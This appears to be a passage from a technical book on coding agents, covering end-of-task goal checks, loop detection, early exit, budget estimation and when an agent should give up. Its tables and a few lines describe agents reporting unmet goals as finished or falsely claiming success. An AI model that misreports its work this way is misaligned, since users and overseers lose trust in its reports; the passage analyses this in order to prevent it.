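Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft, doesn't treat a completed plan as a completed task. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a lead agent called the Orchestrator, which directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator keeps two sets of notes, called ledgers, and works like this:

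1. It writes down the facts in the request, the facts to look up or work out, and some educated guesses. It then makes a plan. All of this goes into the task ledger.
2. Before each action, it fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the request fully satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next? What should that agent do?
3. If the request is satisfied, the work ends. Otherwise the chosen agent acts, and the Orchestrator answers the questions again.
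4. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. When the counter exceeds two, it considers what went wrong, revises the plan, and has all the agents start again with empty contexts.
5. When the work ends, or reaches a limit on time or attempts, the Orchestrator reviews the full transcript and reports an answer or its best guess.

The first question is about the user's request, so knowing that every subtask is done doesn't answer it. One task in GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, is to find the two US cities farthest apart from west to east among those where presidents were born, and to give only their names, in alphabetical order. The team can list the birthplaces, look up their coordinates and find the right pair, but still give the names in geographical order. Every step in the plan would be done, but checking the answer against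 the request would show that it wasn't ready.

The Orchestrator answers from its ledgers and the agents' conversation. Like Claude Code's evaluator, it would therefore probably not detect that the browsing agent had missed a birthplace. It also wrote the plan, so if it missed a requirement at the start, it may miss it again in every round.

Fourney and colleagues tested the ledgers by replacing the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next. Performance on GAIA fell by 31%. But the simpler version also had no plan, no way to detect loops and no specific instructions for the other agents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the question about the request contributed. With GPT-4o, the model used in the experiment, the full system answered only 32% of GAIA's test questions, compared with 92% for people.

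Cemri and colleagues came closer to testing the final check in their experiment with ChatDev. Adding a step that checked the program against the high-level objective raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points, with the same model and requests. Clearer role descriptions raised it by 9.4 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes such changes as plausible for the systems in which researchers tried them, but not as a recipe for agents in general.

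### Rechecking the parts and testing the whole

An agent can do three things before it finishes to guard against the four routes. First, it can recheck the earlier subtasks against the current files, which may reveal the replaced customer list or the missing pages. Rechecking every subgoal also helped the simulated block-stacking robot.

It can then check the handoffs, for example by confirming that the mailing program can read the list. *Maat* (2026) does this with fixed rules instead of a model. At each handoff, a program looks for missing fields and for names or values that changed on the way, and compares the output with the original requirements. The paper matches these checks to MAST's failure types only conceptually, so the matching doesn't show how many failures the checks would prevent.

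Finally, the agent can test the parent goal on the assembled product. It should base the test on the user's own words, because a test based on the plan will have the same gaps as the plan. For the reminders, the agent could set up a trial mailbox and five invented customers, including one with two unpaid March invoices, one who has paid, and one whose unpaid invoice is from April. It would then run the whole process and count the letters. The customer with two invoices is included to test the word "one" in the user's request, and the lead agent would have to notice that word to include her.

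The earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much these checks help. Suppose that rechecking finds four in five of the wrong marks and the agent repairs those subtasks, so that each mark is right 99% of the time. Suppose also that the final test detects four in five of the remaining failures and never rejects good work, and that the agent reports the detected failures to the user instead of trying again.

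| Checks | Goal met | Goal unmet, and the user knows | Goal unmet, but reported as finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0% | 46% |
| Rechecking subtasks | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| Final test | 54% | 37% | 9% |
| Both | 81% | 15% | 4% |

Rechecking raises the success rate, but never above 90%, because it can't make correct parts fit together. The final test removes most of the false successes, but doesn't repair anything by itself. The figures are invented, and a real final test would also reject some good work.

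Rechecking can take a lot of computation. Checking ten subtasks once at the end takes ten checks, while rechecking all the earlier subtasks after each new one takes 45. A harness can avoid most of that work by rechecking only the subtasks whose files have changed since their last check, although this would miss changes outside those files, such as an updated price on a website. Magentic-One's question adds computation in a different way, since the Orchestrator has to reread the ledgers and the conversation before every action.

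Fourney and colleagues suspect that this overhead helps Magentic-One on long tasks but creates extra chances for error on short ones. Their results support this only in part. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web questions, the stronger version of Magentic-One trailed the best rival on easy tasks (73% to 81%) and led on hard ones (15% to 13%). On GAIA, it led on the easiest level (55% to 54%) and trailed on the hardest (23% to 27%).

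## Running too long: step limits, token budgets and when to give up

An agent can keep repeating the same actions even after its harness detects the loop. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, describe a run in which a web-browsing agent kept clicking on the same page and getting the same view. The system recorded that the agent was in a loop, and its lead agent, an Orchestrator like Magentic-One's, gave refined instructions. But the browsing agent repeated the same clicks, and the run ended only when a content filter caused an error.

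Bi and colleagues give formal definitions of two kinds of overrun:

- **Termination miss:** the trajectory contains a final answer, and the agent goes on reasoning or calling tools after it.
- **Step loop:** a block of k steps repeats the k steps just before it, with no observable progress.

A termination miss occurs when an agent keeps acting after it has given a final answer, whether or not the task is complete. If an agent switches on a lamp and then wanders about without reporting it, the extra steps don't count as a miss because it never gave a final answer. Steps taken to correct a mistake after answering do count, even though they are useful.

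Both definitions also require judging whether two steps have the same purpose, which a program can't easily do. Bi and colleagues use a language model for this. On trajectories with inserted faults, covering ten types of failure, their system identified the right type only 42% to 46% of the time.

### Letting an agent leave early

In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of making agents stop sooner. They tested four open-weight models from 2024, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Mistral, on text-based household tasks, science experiments and games. The simulator ended a run when the agent completed the task, and otherwise the agent could continue for up to 40 steps.

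One method adds an instruction to the agent's prompt that lets it choose an "EXIT" action. The other uses an external check. After every step, the harness sends the trajectory to the same model in a separate call for a yes-or-no decision on whether to exit. Because the check uses the same model, it may share the agent's blind spots.

Lu and colleagues measured what each method saved and what it cost:

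wasted steps = total steps − step at which the agent last reached a new subgoal

lost progress = max(progress without early exit − progress with early exit, 0)

If an agent reaches the third of its four subgoals at step 12 and fails at step 17, it has wasted five steps. If it would have completed all four subgoals but exits after three, it has lost 25% of its progress. Successful runs have no wasted steps by definition, so these figures measure how long agents continue when stuck, not how long they continue after success.

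The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and BabyAI, where the agent moves around a grid and handles objects. "Both" means that the check proposes an exit and the agent, with the exit instruction, confirms it.

| Method | ALFWorld: success | Steps | Wasted | BabyAI: success | Steps | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 23.1% | 33.4 | 13.8 | 41.1% | 27.1 | 8.2 |
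| Exit instruction | 14.2% | 15.9 | 4.1 | 41.1% | 25.6 | 5.3 |
| External check | 20.9% | 9.6 | 2.5 | 16.1% | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Both | 21.6% | 16.8 | 4.5 | 46.4% | 25.1 | 6.5 |

The loss in performance is minor for only some combinations, although the paper describes it as minor. In ALFWorld, the external check led to three fewer successes out of 134 tasks and saved about 3,200 steps, or more than 1,000 steps per lost success. In BabyAI, the same check with the same model led to 28 fewer successes out of 112 tasks and saved about 2,300 steps, or 82 per lost success. The check also needs a model call after every step, so computation falls proportionally less than the number of steps.

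The best method also varied by model. In ALFWorld, the exit instruction cut the success rate of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 58.2% to 31.3%, while the external check left it at 57.5%.

The measure of lost progress overstates the harm of exiting early. When Llama used both methods in BabyAI, its average progress rose from 54.6% to 57.3%, yet its lost progress was 6.6%. The formula counts the tasks on which the early-exit run did worse but ignores those on which it did better, so chance differences between the two runs add to the measured loss.

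After an early exit, another agent can continue the work. Lu and colleagues also had a stronger agent take over where the weaker one had left off, which improved performance with the same total number of steps.

### Revising work until it gets worse

An agent can also run too long by revising work that was good enough, as in the web designs where Rajasekaran often preferred a version from the middle of the run. A simple model shows when this is likely. Let p be the chance that the current draft is correct, f the chance that a revision repairs a wrong draft, and b the chance that it breaks a correct one. After one more revision, the chance of a correct draft is

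p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

This is higher than p only if

p < f / (f + b)

Suppose each revision has a 20% chance of fixing a wrong draft (f) and a 5% chance of breaking a correct one (b). Repeated revision then moves the chance of a correct draft toward 80%. A draft with a 60% chance of being correct improves to 65%, 69% and then 72% over three rounds, but one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round. Good drafts therefore need fewer revisions, and a fixed number of rounds can help on hard tasks but do harm on easy ones. A reliable test that rejects any revision worse than the old draft would bring b close to zero. Further rounds would then rarely do harm, but they would still cost money.

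Trying again from the start can also stop helping. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents answer each question several times, using information from several Wikipedia pages, and took the majority answer. When the limit rose from 5 searches to 20, with four times as many tokens, GPT-OSS-20B's share of exactly correct answers rose from 19.4% to 33.4%, but Qwen3-30B's rose only from 28.9% to 29.3%. Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's small gain to it making nearly the same attempt each time. These attempts were independent, but an agent that repeats its earlier reasoning while revising would have the same problem.

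### What a limit can and can't establish

The simplest protection against overrun is a hard limit. Each kind misses something:

| Limit on | What it controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Endless loops | One step may be a click and another a long program |
| Tokens | Most of the cost of running the model | Paid tools and time spent waiting |
| Time | How long the user waits | A slow server can use up the time with little work done |
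| Money | The total bill | Other costs, such as the user's time |

A limit is strict only if the harness blocks any action that the remaining budget can't cover. For example, Codex counts tokens after a tool has finished, so a run can go over its budget.

A run that ends at a limit shows only that the agent hadn't stopped on its own by then. Checking the environment can show whether the task is done, but not whether more steps would have helped finish an incomplete task.

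Statisticians call data from runs stopped at a limit "censored". They use the same term when a medical trial ends while some patients are still well, since researchers know only that those patients will fall ill later, if at all. Counting a run that reached the limit as a failure makes sense if the user needed the result within that limit. But reaching the limit doesn't show that the task was impossible, and if every run stopped at 20 steps, we can't tell from those runs how many would have succeeded at 25.

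### Asking an agent how much it still needs

A limit would waste less if the agent could tell early that it wouldn't finish in time. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this. They recorded complete runs with no budget, then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time, with a summary of what it had used so far. At each turn, the model had to either give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible.

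The tasks came from four environments:

- **Sokoban**, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
- **Search-R1**, questions that require several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- **SWE-bench**, the code-repair tasks, with a limit of 160 turns.
- **Warehouse**, a simulated supply chain with limits on money, time and storage space.

Runs that exceeded the limit counted as failures, so "impossible" meant only that this agent wouldn't finish within this budget.

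For runs that succeeded, Lin and colleagues scored each estimate by whether it contained the true figure and how narrow it was:

score = 1 − (upper − lower) / true remaining budget

An estimate scores zero if its range misses the true figure or is wider than that figure. Suppose an agent needs another 1,000 tokens. An estimate of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. An estimate of 500 to 900 scores zero because it is too low, and one of 200 to 2,000 scores zero because it is too wide to be useful.

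The next table shows the SWE-bench results. The last column is an F1 score, which is high only if the model answers "impossible" at most points in failed runs and most of its "impossible" answers are right.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimates containing the true figure | Detecting failure (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 23.4% |
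| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 32.8% |

Opus solved the most tasks but wasn't the best at judging its budget. GPT-5.2 gave the most accurate intervals, and Gemini was best at detecting failure. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and the quality of the budget estimates. Stronger models have come out since, but a higher success rate alone wouldn't show that they judge their budgets better.

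In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the model underestimated the remaining budget more often than it overestimated it. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. In runs that eventually failed, models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, too late for stopping to save much of the budget.

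Even so, acting on the answers could save a lot. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped at the first answer of "impossible".

| Model | Share of failed runs' tokens saved | Failed runs stopped early | "Impossible" answers during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
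| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings seem surprisingly large given how late models recognise failure. One likely reason is that the rule acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have reversed that answer on the next turn. Savings were largest on Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero on Search-R1, where runs usually ended before any alarm.

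These figures come from recorded runs, so no agent stopped or changed its plan because of its own estimate. Lin and colleagues avoided prompting for estimates during live runs because producing them uses tokens. In a harness that prompted for an estimate at every turn, those tokens would reduce the savings.

### Showing the agent its budget

The easiest way to help an agent manage its budget is to tell it how much remains. In work on budget-aware tool use from November 2025, Google researchers told a search agent how many tool calls it had in total and how many were left. According to the summary in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), a larger budget alone didn't improve the agent's answers, but large models could make better use of it when they had both these figures and strategies for planning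 and verification.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, compared several methods on 765 tasks. Each task had a budget of 50 units and 20 tools with invented prices of 5 to 50 units per call. The table shows how often each agent stayed within its budget and how often it solved the task.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No information about cost | 34.5%, 19.1% | 24.7%, 18.1% |
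| Prices and spending shown | 67.2%, 30.9% | 87.6%, 48.5% |
| Google's method, with overspending blocked | 100%, 53.0% | 100%, 52.8% |
| INTENT | 100%, 63.8% | 100%, 76.0% |

Price information helped a great deal, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about a third of tasks. A harness that needs a firm limit must therefore itself block spending beyond it. The Google row warrants some caution because Liu and colleagues ran that method as a competitor to their own.

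INTENT, their own method, checks whether the agent can afford the rest of its plan. Before a paid call, a trained model simulates the remaining steps as if every call gave the agent what it needed. INTENT then estimates the chance that each call will really do so and adjusts the price:

expected cost of a call = price / chance that it works

A call that costs 10 units and works a quarter of the time has an expected cost of 40, because the agent will need four tries on average. If the plan's total expected cost is more than the agent's remaining budget, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent which steps are likely to be expensive. With GPT-5 nano, INTENT used 2.4 times as many tokens as the agent without cost information, and Google's method used 5.8 times as many.

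### Spending on the most promising branch

In Li and colleagues' Budget-Aware Value Tree, the remaining budget influences which line of work the agent continues. The method keeps several partial answers as branches of a tree. After each search, the model scores how much the new information helped. It tries a different approach if the information added nothing and goes deeper if it helped. Once the branch's score passes a threshold, the model writes an answer.

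Let V be a branch's score and r the fraction of the budget left. The method picks each branch with a probability proportional to

V^(1/r)

Suppose one branch scores 0.8 and another 0.4. The agent has a 67% chance of choosing the better branch with its full budget, 80% with half the budget left, and 94% with a quarter left. It therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on higher-scoring branches as the budget runs down.

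With a limit of 5 searches, GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% of the questions exactly, slightly more than majority voting achieved with 20 searches. Qwen3-30B reached 38.6%. Li and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, using GPT-OSS-20B at a medium budget. Majority voting scored 26.8%, a tree with randomly chosen branches 21.5%, a tree with scores 30.9%, and the full method 38.8%. Keeping several branches open therefore did worse than majority voting when the agent chose between them at random, but better when it used scores.

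This method controls how the agent spends its budget more than when it stops. The agent normally continues until the budget is gone, even after it has found an answer, in case another branch gives a better one. If it still has no answer when the budget is nearly gone, the method makes the model write one from the best branch. This answer may have little evidence behind it.

### Comparing value with cost

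Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, study the decision to stop more directly. Their method decides how many tools a harness should make available before a run begins, working down a list ranked by relevance. If the only choice is between stopping and adding one more tool, the harness should add it when

increase in expected value / cost of the tool ≥ λ

Here λ is the amount of task value that offsets one unit of cost. The formula uses the increase in value because a relevant tool can still add nothing to the tools already chosen.

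As with clarifying questions, an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. For example, a refund may require both the order and the payment record, with neither useful alone. Feng and colleagues therefore train their method to compare stopping now with the best result available further down the list. In live customer-service tests, it reduced the average number of information-reading tools from 7 to 4.4, with about the same task success.

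### Training agents to stay within a budget

Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, used reinforcement learning to train agents to manage their own budgets. The agents were two small Qwen3.5 models, trained mainly on AppWorld's everyday apps. On each turn, the researchers showed the agent its total and remaining budget of steps, tokens or API calls. They varied the budget from task to task during training.

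They compared several ways of rewarding the agent. Two of the simplest differ only in how they treat overspending:

| Outcome | "Gate" reward | "Gate-Neg" reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within the budget | 1 | 1 |
| Not solved, within the budget | 0 | 0 |
| Solved, over the budget | 0 | −1 |
| Not solved, over the budget | 0 | −1 |

Under Gate, an agent that can't finish in time gets zero whether it stops or carries on, so it has no reason to give up. Under Gate-Neg it does have a reason, since a last attempt that will either solve the task within the budget or overspend is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%.

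The results fit this difference. Agents trained with Gate-Neg were generally the best at staying within the budget. But at solving tasks within the budget, they were on average 6.0 percentage points behind the best method, compared with 3.3 points for Gate. The smallest gap, 2.9 points, came from a reward that penalized both how often agents exceeded the budget and by how much. Cutting off training runs at the limit gave a gap of 7.6 points. Agents seem to learn more when they can exceed the budget during training and get a lower reward for it.

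Agents trained with budget rewards also made more API calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. An agent trained only to solve the task made about one call per step whatever its budget. The stronger budget rewards also helped with budgets that weren't in the training data and on a different set of personal-assistant tasks. But Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kind of budget, so they haven't shown that one agent can manage steps, tokens and money together.

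Training an agent to estimate its budget seems to transfer less well. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to make the estimates in one environment and tested them in another, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward.

### When to give up

The general decision can be worked out with some simple assumptions. Suppose that finishing a task is worth $20 and each step costs $0.50. There is a 70% chance that the agent can solve the task at all. If it can, each step has a 10% chance of finishing it. The agent should continue while

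chance that the next step finishes the task × value of finishing > cost of the step

The chance must therefore stay above 0.50 / 20, or 2.5%.

At the start, the chance is 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%, so the first step is clearly worthwhile. Each failed step then makes it more likely that the task is one the agent can't solve. If the task is solvable, the chance of n failures in a row is 0.9ⁿ. If it isn't, the agent fails every time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the task is solvable after n failures is

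qₙ = (0.7 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.7 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.3)

The chance that the next step finishes the task is a tenth of this.

| Failed steps so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next step finishes it | Expected value of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 7.0% | $1.40 |
| 5 | 58% | 5.8% | $1.16 |
| 10 | 45% | 4.5% | $0.90 |
| 15 | 32% | 3.2% | $0.65 |
| 18 | 26% | 2.6% | $0.52 |
| 19 | 24% | 2.4% | $0.48 |

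Another step is still barely worth taking after 18 failures but not after 19, so the agent should give up after the 19th. Looking one step ahead is enough here because the chance of success falls with every failure, so if the next step isn't worth taking, no later one will be.

The $9.50 already spent doesn't affect the decision. The agent also doesn't need to show that the task is impossible, and there is still a 24% chance that it is solvable. Solvable tasks that the agent abandons will make up about 9% of all tasks, but finding them would cost more than they are worth.

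The next table compares this rule with a lower and a higher limit.

| Maximum steps | Tasks finished | Average cost | Average gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | $3.78 | $5.34 |
| 19 | 61% | $5.88 | **$6.23** |
| 40 | 69% | $9.45 | $4.34 |

With a limit of 40 steps, the agent finishes the most tasks but has the lowest gain, because it spends $20 on every task it can't solve. The agent should keep trying longer when a task is worth more, but the number of attempts should grow more slowly than the task's value. If finishing were worth $100 instead of $20, the agent should give up after 36 failures.

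Real agents break several of these assumptions:

- **The agent may be too optimistic.** If it starts out 95% sure that the task is solvable when the true figure is 70%, it will continue for 39 steps and lose about $1.75 per task compared with the best rule. The errors in *BAGEN* point in this direction.
- **Steps aren't independent.** An agent that repeats the same failed search learns nothing new, and its chance of success on the next try may be close to zero. It should then give up or change its approach well before the 19th failure.
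- **Many steps can't finish anything.** Reading the invoice program doesn't repair the date filter, so the first step has no chance of finishing the task. Applied literally, the rule would stop the agent before it began. The agent should instead compare the cost of a whole plan with the chance that the plan works.
- **Later steps may cost more.** The conversation grows with each step, and the model has to process more text.
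- **The agent may not recognise success.** It could finish at step 8 and carry on until step 19, or falsely claim success at step 3.
- **Stopping may have its own cost.** Giving up halfway through an edit can leave a program unable to start, so the agent should keep enough of its budget to undo the change and report what it tried.

Giving up may also be worth something if a person or a stronger agent can take over. Suppose handing over the task is worth $8 on average after costs, regardless of when it happens or whether the first agent could have solved the task. Finishing the task is then worth only $12 more to the user than handing it over. The agent should continue only while the chance that the next step finishes the task is above 0.50 / 12, or about 4.2%, so it should hand over after 12 failures instead of giving up after 19.

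A developer can use earlier runs of similar tasks to estimate the chance that an agent will finish at its next step. For the 20th step, the developer counts how many of the runs still unfinished after 19 steps finish at the 20th. A run stopped by a 15-step limit should be included in the counts only up to step 15, since nobody knows what it would have done next. If every run had the same 15-step limit, the developer can't tell from the records whether a 16th step is worthwhile and has to let some runs continue past the limit to find out.
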